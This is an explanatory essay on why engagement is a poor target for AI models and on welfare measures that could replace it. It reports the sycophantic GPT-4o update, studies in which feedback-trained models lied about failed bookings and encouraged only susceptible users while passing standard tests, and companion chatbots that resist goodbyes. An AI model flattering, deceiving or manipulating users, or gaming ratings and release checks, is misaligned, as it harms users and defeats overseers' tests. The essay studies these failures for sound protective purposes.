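In their model, a person looking through posts or videos has impulses and considered preferences, and the two can conflict. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the person moves on to the next one on impulse. Otherwise they stop and consider whether to stay. There is also a probability *q* after each item that they still have a considered interest in seeing more. While that interest lasts, an item is worth *v* on average, and every item takes up time worth *W*. This gives two formulas:

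items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted on reflection. The second covers the items they consumed after the point when they would rather have left. If the net benefit of a visit would be negative, the person stays away.

The table shows some results when each item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1.

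| Version | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as the user will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two versions have equally long sessions, but one is worth 10 to the user and the other nothing. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the product harder to stop using, sessions will keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits.

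Content that is hard to put down can also be more valuable. If *v* rises from 2 by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in *p*, net benefit peaks at 6, when *p* is 0.5 and the session lasts 6 items. But sessions keep lengthening to about 13.6 items, by which point the benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to the peak.

The model fits a video feed better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's user has to type each new message, which gives them more chances to stop and think. A chatbot that ends every answer by offering to do one more thing removes some of the effort of continuing. In the model, a person's considered preferences also count as their real ones. That seems right for someone who regrets staying up until three, but less so for someone who is glad they did.

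### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies can use a bad target to train a model, as well as to choose between finished versions. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, the company scores them with one or more reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If one of those signals is users' ratings, the model learns to write answers that people like at the time.

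On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

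The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

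A thumbs-up is a better proxy for benefit than a session count because the person has at least judged the answer. But they judge it before acting on it. Someone who asks whether to resign may be delighted to hear that resigning would be brave, then realise three months later that it was a mistake.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small experiment, users' ratings and usage also looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI favoured the test results and user data over their impressions and released the update.

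Companies have some reason to trust experiments over hunches. Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. But an experiment can only correct hunches about what it measures. Short tests may also be biased towards warm chatbots, because their appeal fades over a month.

OpenAI wrote both accounts, and neither includes an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. They are still good evidence that a model can do well on user feedback while treating users badly, because OpenAI had reason to prefer a different explanation. The company has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the experiments look good.

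### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how badly training on ratings can go wrong. They started with a small version of Llama that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by language models, which in effect gave it a thumbs up or down. They trained it to produce more of what these users liked, then repeated the cycle with the new model.

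In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

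In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rated the chatbot well when it encouraged them. The model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and encouraged them, but gave everyone else sensible advice. In 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, only about 20 would involve a susceptible user, so a company could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

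Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a company more confident in a model that was still dangerous.

The clues made this fairly easy because they implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. However, the researchers found similar results without giving the model that information. A bigger weakness is that the experiments included no real users. They also used small models that are now old, although the same kinds of behaviour appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the first. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in real products. Training a model to increase return visits would carry a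 similar risk if some people return more often to a chatbot that encourages their worst ideas.

Memory could make targeting easier by giving a model more clues about what a user will reward. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. Notifications are a simpler way to raise use. A message in which an AI companion says it misses the user may bring them back whether or not they wanted to talk, so a company that judges its tests by return visits will tend to send more such messages.

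### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps can also increase use at the moment someone tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined how often people say goodbye to chatbots. People said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of conversations in three data sets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times on each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others hinted at something the user would miss, implied that the chatbot would suffer, or described physically holding the user back.

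| App | Manipulative replies | Had ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Flourish, the wellbeing app from the trial with American students, shows that an app can let people leave politely. The figures don't show that anyone at the other companies designed these replies to keep people talking. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend may act jealous because that is its role. But a company that judges its chatbots by session length has little reason to remove such replies, because they make sessions longer.

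In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye. When the chatbot said goodbye normally, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing first, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other kinds of manipulative reply had smaller effects, but each kept people longer than a normal goodbye.

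The analysis pointed to curiosity as the main reason people stayed after the "one more thing" message, and to anger as a reason they sent more messages after every kind of manipulative reply. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in 75% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. One participant asked whether the chatbot was threatening them, a question that would count as engagement if engagement were measured by the number of messages.

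An extra 80 seconds does little harm in itself, and these people had been told to say goodbye to a chatbot they had just met. The effect on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year could be larger or smaller.

In a later experiment, manipulative goodbyes also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. A company that tracked cancellations might therefore drop the needy messages and keep the "one more thing" message, which increased use the most and drew a negative reaction from only 4% of the people who kept writing.

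### What the companies say

Companies have a reasonable case for counting return visits, because people mostly stop using things that don't help them. The Bing team reasoned the same way. In August 2025, OpenAI said its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and argued that people who find ChatGPT really helpful will subscribe for the long term. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

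OpenAI repeated the point when it announced that it would test advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and promises to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI could keep that promise about time and still optimise for return visits, which it said in 2025 it pays attention to. Version B would win a test scored on return visits, however short each visit was. But a company can track return visits without trying to increase them, and people outside OpenAI can't easily tell whether it is trying to.

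Anthropic takes a firmer position in *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026. It says it will keep ads out of Claude because even ads separate from the answers would give it a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. "The most useful AI interaction might be a short one," it says. It also says it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and benefits from drawing this contrast.

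### Ads and subscriptions

OpenAI (2026) began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called ads a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. That was still a small part of the company's revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue*.

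OpenAI aims to bring in $100 billion a year from ads by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Ad revenue at the August rate comes to a little under $1 a year per ChatGPT user. The goal would require about $83 a year from each of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The company could make up the difference by adding users, charging more for each ad or showing more ads, and showing more ads is easier if people use ChatGPT more.

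OpenAI's rules partly limit this incentive. The company says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and when it announced its ad test, it ruled out ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. A long conversation about someone's depression should therefore earn OpenAI no ad revenue, although the same person's other conversations still could. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *The New York Times* that the commercial incentives are strong, according to the trade site Communicate.

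The source of revenue can affect the choice between the two versions of the assistant. The Next Web reports that some buyers could get ChatGPT ads for as little as $15 per thousand showings, and ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan costs $8 a month in the United States. The table uses these prices and assumes one ad per session.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60 | 30 |
| Revenue from ads | $8.70 | $11.85 |
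| Monthly revenue if only the people it helped subscribe | $480 | $240 |
| Monthly revenue if only the people still trying subscribe | $320 | $560 |

With ads, the worse version earns 36% more, at least until disappointed users leave. OpenAI has also introduced payment per click, which weakens the link between ad revenue and sessions but doesn't remove it, since each session is another chance of a click. With subscriptions, which version earns more depends on who keeps paying. People who use an assistant for many kinds of work will probably pay for the one that solves their problems, but people who subscribe because of a single problem may cancel once it is solved.

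A flat monthly fee gives a company less reason to lengthen sessions, because longer sessions use more computing power and bring in no extra money. But the company still has an incentive to keep people from leaving. Replika and Character.ai had no ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet both resisted users' goodbyes more often than Chai, which had ads.

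## What could be measured instead of engagement?

To find out whether its assistant helps people, a company can track their symptoms, check whether their problems stayed solved, test what they can do alone, or take the assistant away from some of them and compare them with those who kept it. These are *welfare measures*, which assess whether someone's life, health, skills or progress toward their goals improved. They all cost more than counting visits, and each can mislead in a different way, so the right combination depends on what people use the assistant for.

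### Change on a symptom scale

For an assistant meant to treat depression, the obvious measure is the PHQ-9, taken at the start and again some weeks later. But people answer the same questions a little differently from one day to the next, so a score can change when the person hasn't. Jacobson and Truax's solution was to divide the change by the amount that error alone would typically produce:

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff, where S_diff = s√(2(1 − r))

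Here x₁ and x₂ are the first and second scores, s is the standard deviation of scores in the group, and r is the scale's reliability, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). RC is the *reliable change index*. If nobody had really changed, about 95% of people would have an index between −1.96 and 1.96, so a change counts as reliable if its index falls outside that range.

If s is 5 and r is 0.85, S_diff is about 2.74, and 1.96 times that is about 5.4. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a person's score has to change by at least 6 points to exceed that. A drop from 16 to 12 gives an index of −1.46, which could easily be error, while a drop from 16 to 9 gives −2.56, which probably isn't.

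The threshold depends on the group as well as the questionnaire. *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) also used 6 points, but its patients' starting scores had a standard deviation of 6.2, which would raise the threshold to 7 with a reliability of 0.85. The rule is only for judging individuals. Errors mostly cancel out in an average, so a company comparing two versions of an assistant on thousands of people could detect a difference of one point.

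Delgadillo and colleagues point out that a patient who starts at 22 or more can't show reliable worsening, because the scale stops at 27. Similarly, nobody who starts below 6 can show reliable improvement. That lower limit would rule out many users of a general assistant, since the American adults in the survey described earlier averaged between 6 and 7.5.

The main difficulty is getting people to answer questionnaires. Forand and colleagues had PHQ-9 answers for nearly every therapy session, but the largest study of Ash had measured scores for very few of its users. App users have no appointments to prompt them, and the company also needs answers from people who have stopped using the app.

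### Progress against an expected curve

A final score comes too late to help someone whose treatment is failing, and therapists are bad at noticing such cases. *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and Wolpert, 2025) describes a study in which therapists expected 3 of their 550 patients to get worse, and 40 did.

An *expected-response curve* shows how earlier patients with the same starting score typically progressed. Delgadillo and colleagues used English health service records to calculate the range that should contain the scores of 80% of patients at each session, for each starting score. If a patient's depression or anxiety score was above that range, the software showed the therapist a red signal and classed the patient as *not on track*.

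The researchers randomly assigned 77 therapists to work with these signals or with a plain graph of each patient's scores. Therapists in the first group also had a day's training, which taught them to discuss a red signal with the patient and then with their supervisor.

Among patients who were not on track, those whose therapists had the signals finished about one point lower on the PHQ-9, an effect size of 0.23. The effect size was 0.19 for anxiety and 0.22 for everyday functioning. Patients whose therapists had no signals had 1.7 times the odds of getting reliably worse. The signals did not significantly increase the share of patients who reliably improved, and had no clear effect on patients who were on track.

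Patients attended an average of 6.54 sessions with the signals and 6.35 without. Neither attendance nor dropout differed significantly, so a company tracking only attendance would have missed the benefit.

The software classed 1,288 of the 2,233 patients (58%) as not on track. Only about 10% of typical patients should be above an 80% range at any one session, so the total is probably high because two scales and several sessions gave each patient many chances to trigger a signal. An app that referred everyone with a red signal to a human therapist might refer most of its users.

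In *Cost-effectiveness of feedback-informed psychological treatment*, Delgadillo, McMillan and colleagues (2021) estimated that the signals added only about £15 per patient to the cost of treatment, including training, though the true figure could be zero. They calculated that each extra reliable improvement cost £187, based on a gain of 8 percentage points. But their odds ratio of 1.23, which was not statistically significant, implies a gain of at most about 5 points. That would raise the cost per extra improvement to around £290, still roughly the cost of treating one patient (£273.50).

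*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) reports that giving therapists or patients regular feedback on progress had a small average effect on symptoms (0.15) across 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Dropout was slightly lower with feedback (20.9% compared with 24.5%), and the number of sessions did not change significantly. The other meta-analyses in the 2025 review that report an overall effect range from 0.07 to 0.40.

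The information and tools that therapists receive with the warning seem to matter. Among patients who were not on track, the effect was 0.04 when therapists received only raw scores, 0.12 when they also had expected curves, and 0.36 when they had tools for working out what was wrong. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences might explain part of the pattern. De Jong, Douglas and Wolpert suggest that a warning alone can be demoralising if the therapist doesn't know what to do about it. In some trials, up to half of the therapists didn't use the feedback.

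The benefit also looks larger on the scale that therapists watch. The average effect was 0.19 when researchers measured the outcome with the same questionnaire they used for feedback, but 0.08 when they used a separate one. Patients may learn to give more favourable answers on a form they know their therapist will read, or therapists may concentrate on the problems the form covers. In the English trial, everyday functioning improved even though therapists received no signals about it, so the benefit there probably went beyond better answers on the watched scales.

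Software can make similar predictions without a therapist. *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure* (Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues, 2022) examined predictions for 200 patients in a trial of online CBT for insomnia. The trial identified people at risk of failure early so that their treatment could change. Meyer and colleagues propose that digital programmes use expected curves to identify people who have improved quickly or reached a plateau, some of whom may need less of the programme.

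Being on track only means doing about as well as earlier patients, so a service with poor past results will have curves that are easy to meet. The curves also become less representative as therapy goes on, because many people who improved quickly have already left.

### Use per solved problem

Another approach is to measure how much use it takes to get a good result. In the earlier example with two versions of an assistant, Version A took 9.7 sessions per solved problem and Version B took 26.3. Unlike the total number of sessions, this measure shows that Version A is better.

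The calculation has to include sessions from users the assistant didn't help. Everyone it helped needed three sessions with either version, so a company that counted only those users would find no difference between the two.

Counting only the patients who respond also makes treatment look faster. In Forand's study, patients who responded to therapy took a median of 6 sessions to do so, but it took about 10 sessions for half of all patients to respond. There is no median time to remission for all patients, because fewer than half reached it.

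A bad product can still score best on this measure. Suppose Version C solves 30 problems in three sessions each, like Version B, but is so discouraging that the other 70 people give up after one session.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total sessions | 580 | 790 | 160 |
| Sessions per solved problem | 9.7 | 26.3 | 5.3 |

Version C has the best ratio because it wastes less of people's time, but it helps half as many people as Version A. A company therefore also needs to look at the share of problems solved.

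Therapy researchers have also compared how much patients improve with how many sessions they attend. In *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* (Lucock, Halstead and colleagues, 2015), patients whose therapists received feedback improved by 0.56 standard deviations in an average of 12.8 sessions, compared with 0.43 in 20.1 sessions for an earlier group without feedback. That is about 23 sessions per standard deviation of improvement with feedback and 47 without. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

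A lower average may not be the right goal for everyone. The systematic review *Feedback from Outcome Measures and Treatment Effectiveness, Treatment Efficiency, and Collaborative Practice* found that feedback made treatment less efficient for patients who were not on track in four of six studies, and more efficient for patients who were on track in two of four. This may be a sensible use of therapists' time if they were giving more sessions to struggling patients and fewer to those who were recovering.

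The hardest part is deciding when a problem is solved. It's easy to check whether a refund has arrived, but someone who asks for help with a difficult sister may not know for months whether the advice worked. Many people who talk to an AI companion have no problem to solve, so the ratio is meaningless for them.

### Asking again later

People give a thumbs-up before they have acted on an answer, so a company can ask them again weeks or months later how things turned out. Later ratings also help a company judge a whole product, because a warm chatbot's early appeal can fade.

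Delayed ratings take time to collect, and many people won't reply. Suppose an assistant helped 600 of 1,000 people. If 60% of the people it helped answer the survey but only 20% of the others do, 82% of the replies will be positive. If the response rates are reversed, only 33% will be. Paying a small random sample enough that most reply is better than sending everyone a survey that few will answer.

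Ratings given later can still be wrong. People forget what an assistant told them, and good advice sometimes turns out badly. A man who took a sensible job at a company that unexpectedly collapsed may blame the chatbot that helped him choose it. Answers to specific questions, such as whether the user had the conversation they were planning or had to redo the work, depend less on mood and hindsight.

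The company can also ask people whether they would choose to spend the same amount of time again, and whether they opened the app because they wanted something or out of habit. The answers could help distinguish a product that people value from one that is just hard to stop using, even if sessions with both are equally long.

Anthropic cites research on earlier technologies suggesting that compulsive or pressured use may be more closely tied to wellbeing than time spent is. According to 虎嗅网, 69% of Claude users in Anthropic's survey said they could easily go a day without AI if they wanted to, and 73% scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for using AI deliberately.

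But people can endorse use that harms them. Someone may be very happy with an AI companion that always takes their side in arguments, even though their partner is unhappy with it. A student may dislike an AI tutor that makes her work through every problem, and be glad of it only after the exam. How comfortable people are with their own use is therefore useful evidence about compulsion and regret, but weak evidence about benefit.

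### What people can do without the product

If an assistant is meant to teach something, the most direct measure is a test that users take without it, like the exam in the Turkish school experiment.

Self-reports are a poor measure of learning. According to 虎嗅网, 80% of the Claude users interviewed about skills said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, but 69% of the new skills they described involved relying on AI. For example, someone who can now build a website with Claude may not be able to fix it alone. Over six months, people's average rating of their own capabilities fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. A quarter of that age group reported that some skill had declined, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

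These numbers could reflect real losses, or people could have raised their standards after watching an AI do the same work. A short test without AI, repeated after six months, would help distinguish the two.

For mental-health programmes, Meyer and colleagues suggest a measure for each stage between opening an app and benefiting from it. The app can record whether someone finished an exercise, such as writing down a gloomy thought and the evidence against it, and then briefly test whether they understood the exercise. To find out whether people use the skill in daily life, the company can send them short questions during the day, collect data from their phones, or ask them to keep a log.

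Some evidence links using skills to feeling better. De Jong, Douglas and Wolpert describe a ten-day CBT course in which patients reported daily on their symptoms and how they were applying what they had learned. Those who used the skills more, and felt more confident in them, had fewer symptoms and greater wellbeing. This doesn't show that the skills caused the improvement, because it is easier to practise on a good day.

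Phone data save people from answering questions but are intrusive and hard to interpret. A week spent at home might mean that someone is depressed, has flu or has a new baby. Tests of unaided skill don't suit the many people who don't want the skill, such as the café owner with the French supplier.

### Taking the product away

None of the measures so far can show by itself what would have happened without the assistant. For that, a company needs a comparison group. It can keep a random group of users, called a *holdout*, on the old version for several months, or pay a random group to stop using the product, as in the trial that blocked ChatGPT and other assistants. It should measure everyone in both groups, including people who stopped using the product.

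These experiments have to be fairly large. A simple comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. If only 28% of people answer the final survey, about the share of Claude users who answered Anthropic's follow-up, the company would have to start with around 5,600 in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find that many, but paying them is expensive and the results take time. Withholding a support chatbot from somebody in a crisis could also be dangerous.

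Taking a tool away from users to measure its benefit can exaggerate how much it has helped them. Suppose a programmer finished 8 tasks a week before she had an AI assistant and finishes 10 with it. After two years she is out of practice, so when researchers take the assistant away she finishes only 6. They would credit it with 4 extra tasks a week, but with it she finishes only 2 more than she did before she had it. The other 2 make up for skill she has lost. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly delaying access for new users, though they would then have to wait two years to learn the effects of two years of use.

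Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking how much money people would want in exchange for giving it up. To get honest answers, researchers make real offers and pay some people to stop using the product. The figure is in pounds or dollars, so researchers can compare very different products, and it includes benefits that questionnaires leave out.

People can demand a lot of money to give up something that isn't making them happier. In a 2018 experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, the typical American Facebook user wanted about $100 to leave the site for four weeks, yet those who were paid to leave reported slightly higher wellbeing. Users may have valued things that a wellbeing survey doesn't measure, such as news about friends, or they may have wanted Facebook more than they enjoyed it.

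The price also depends on whether other people keep using the product. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to give it up together. Something similar could happen with AI at work, where an employee may need an assistant mainly because colleagues have one. Wealthy people also usually ask for more money than poor people, so adding up these prices gives more weight to the wealthy.

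### Scoring conversations automatically

Surveys and experiments are slow, so companies would like to judge users' welfare from conversations they already have. An AI model can score thousands of these conversations overnight for signs of distress, dependence or good advice.

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses designed by researchers at Stanford and Oxford, each on about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May. This gave outside researchers more evidence from real use than most could collect themselves, but the sample left out business customers. Webull, an investment platform, reported that in the early results, users tended to react well to warm replies and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. If so, a company that scored conversations by users' reactions would penalise Claude for disagreeing, even when it was right to disagree.

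Researchers also test models with invented conversations. DarkBench, published in 2025, has 660 prompts designed to bring out manipulative behaviour, such as flattering users or trying to befriend them so that they stay. HumaneBench, released later that year by the group Building Humane Technology, gave 15 models 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Other AI models scored the answers. Most of the tested models behaved much worse when researchers told them to disregard people's wellbeing.

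A test like this costs little and can catch obviously harmful behaviour, such as the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update, before a release. But neither benchmark tracked outcomes for real users, so neither shows that people who talk to a higher-scoring model end up better off.

Kirk's trial comes closest to testing that link. Warmth affected people's attachment but had no discernible effect on their health, so a benchmark that penalized models for seeking relationships would have predicted attachment fairly well, but not health. It might predict health better over a longer period or among more vulnerable people.

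In a few cases, researchers have checked scores based on real conversations against users' own answers. One example is the model that estimates PHQ-9 scores for users of Ash, though its makers haven't yet shown that it can track one person's improvement.

### Two scorecards

Suppose a company makes a support assistant for people with depression and randomly assigns 1,000 people to the current version and 1,000 to a new one. Everyone starts with a PHQ-9 score between 10 and 21, so all of them have room to get reliably better or worse. After eight weeks, the company contacts everyone, whether or not they still use the assistant. The numbers are invented.

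| Support assistant, after eight weeks | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably better on the PHQ-9 | 250 people | 300 people |
| Reliably worse on the PHQ-9 | 60 people | 40 people |
| Total sessions | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Sessions per person reliably better | 80 | 50 |
| Saw a friend in the past week | 600 people | 620 people |
| Would choose the same amount of use again | 700 people | 720 people |

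The new version is better for users, although they use it 25% less. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but they give the company no reason to think the improvement in symptoms came at the expense of friendships or left people feeling less in control.

The same company also makes an assistant for office work and tests a new version on another 2,000 people. It checks each finished task a month later and excludes any that somebody had to redo. It also asks people at the start which skills they want to keep, and tests those skills without AI at the end.

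| Work assistant, after four weeks of use | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished and still good a month later | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Working time per good task | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total sessions | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Average score on skills people want to keep | 70% | 66% |
| Average PHQ-9 score | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The new version of the work assistant gets 20% more sessions because it is more useful. If the company always preferred the version with more sessions, it would choose correctly for office work and wrongly for depression. Always preferring fewer sessions would reverse both choices. The PHQ-9 distinguishes between the two support assistants but not the two work assistants, and the number of finished tasks would be a poor measure of recovery from depression.

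A single score combining all these rows would need a weight for each one, and the weights would hide the most difficult choice. The new work assistant produces 3,000 more good tasks but leaves people 4 points worse at skills they want to keep. An experienced accountant a year from retirement might accept that, while a trainee with professional exams in June might not. The company could offer the trainee a version that makes her do more of the work herself, and judge that version mainly by her unaided score.

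## How could a welfare measure steer an assistant without being gamed?

A company can use a welfare measure as a reward in training, as a condition for releasing a new version, or as a warning that a particular user is getting worse. The risk of gaming is greatest in training, because training tries huge numbers of replies and reinforces whatever raises the score. It is safer to use slow, independent measures to approve releases and simple ones to spot people in trouble. It is also safer to train on welfare only where the assistant can't raise its score by persuading the user.

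### Rewards, release conditions and alarms

Suppose one in 10,000 ways of replying raises people's reported wellbeing without helping them, perhaps by telling them how much better they seem just before a questionnaire appears. If a company compares five finished versions of an assistant that nobody designed around the questionnaire, there is about a 1 in 2,000 chance that any of them does this. A training process that tries 100,000 ways of replying will produce the trick about ten times and make it more common each time.

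A release condition is harder to game, but it can still be gamed. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless versions, a team that submits 20 slightly different useless versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The company can reduce this risk by requiring a good result to repeat in a new group of users, and it can keep the release measure out of training. In the therapy studies, feedback appeared to help about twice as much on the questionnaire therapists were watching as on a separate one, which is a good reason to approve releases with a questionnaire that wasn't used in training.

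Nobody uses an alarm for individual users to choose between versions of an assistant, so there is little pressure to game it until somebody starts counting alarms. A 2025 California law, SB 243, requires companies to report each year how many users their companion chatbots referred to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That number could fall because fewer people were in crisis or because the company had made its detector less sensitive. If regulators praised low numbers, companies would have a reason to make their detectors less sensitive.

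### Rating advice after its consequences

A thumbs-up usually comes before anyone has acted on the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested *hindsight simulation*, which shows raters what would probably happen next before they rate the advice.

In the main experiment, an assistant advised a shopper choosing between three products. The assistant could see every feature of each product, but the shopper had to ask about them. In ordinary training, a simulated shopper rated the conversation as soon as it ended. An assistant that falsely said a television had 8K resolution could get a good rating, because the shopper expected to be happy with the television.

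With hindsight simulation, the shopper chose a product and another AI model simulated whether it met the shopper's needs. The shopper gave a rating only after the simulation, so the lie no longer earned the assistant a better one. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the shopper, so the assistant can't use its claims to make the forecast more optimistic.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained assistants.

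| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a choice was 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. People advised by the first assistant averaged −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Yet they initially rated their assistant as highly as the other group rated theirs.

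These models were small and are now old, and they gave prepared answers in only ten shopping scenarios. The researchers also told participants what to look for, and a television's resolution is far easier to check than advice about a marriage.

An assistant trained with hindsight simulation can also exploit the simulator's mistakes about the world. If the simulator always predicts that frank talks with managers will go well, the assistant will learn to recommend them to everyone, including people whose managers will fire them for it. A company could reduce this risk by comparing a sample of the simulated outcomes with what happened to users months later. Training on real outcomes would be safer still, but much slower.

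### Predicting slow outcomes from early signals

A company that doesn't want to wait six months for each result can try to predict it with a *surrogate index*, which combines several early signals into one forecast of a later outcome. The company first uses old records to work out how the signals relate to the outcome, then runs a short experiment and compares the forecasts for the experiment's two groups.

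For example, suppose a company's records of people with depression give this formula:

predicted PHQ-9 improvement at six months = 1 + 0.6 × (improvement at two weeks) + 0.5 × (days with a friend in the second week)

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average PHQ-9 improvement at two weeks | 2 points | 3 points |
| Average days with a friend in the second week | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted improvement at six months | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |

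The new version looks better by 0.6 points. But suppose it achieved the extra early improvement by reassuring people that they could put off difficult conversations. They feel relieved after two weeks, but their problems grow, and by six months they have improved by only 2.5 points, so choosing by the index would have meant choosing the wrong version.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. The company must assign people to versions at random, and the relationship between early signals and later outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. The third assumption, *surrogacy*, usually causes the trouble. It requires that once we know someone's early signals and background, knowing which version they used would not help us predict their outcome. The invented example breaks this assumption because putting off a conversation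 affects the outcome without changing either signal. Asking users whether they had the conversation would help.

Differences between people can also make old records misleading. Someone with supportive friends may improve early and still be well six months later, even if the early improvement didn't cause the later one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such differences makes long-term effects look too large. In the worst case, early engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

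Targeting the signals can also break the formula. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends people a notification every seventh day. Engagement at 7 days goes up, but it no longer predicts engagement at 60 days as it did before.

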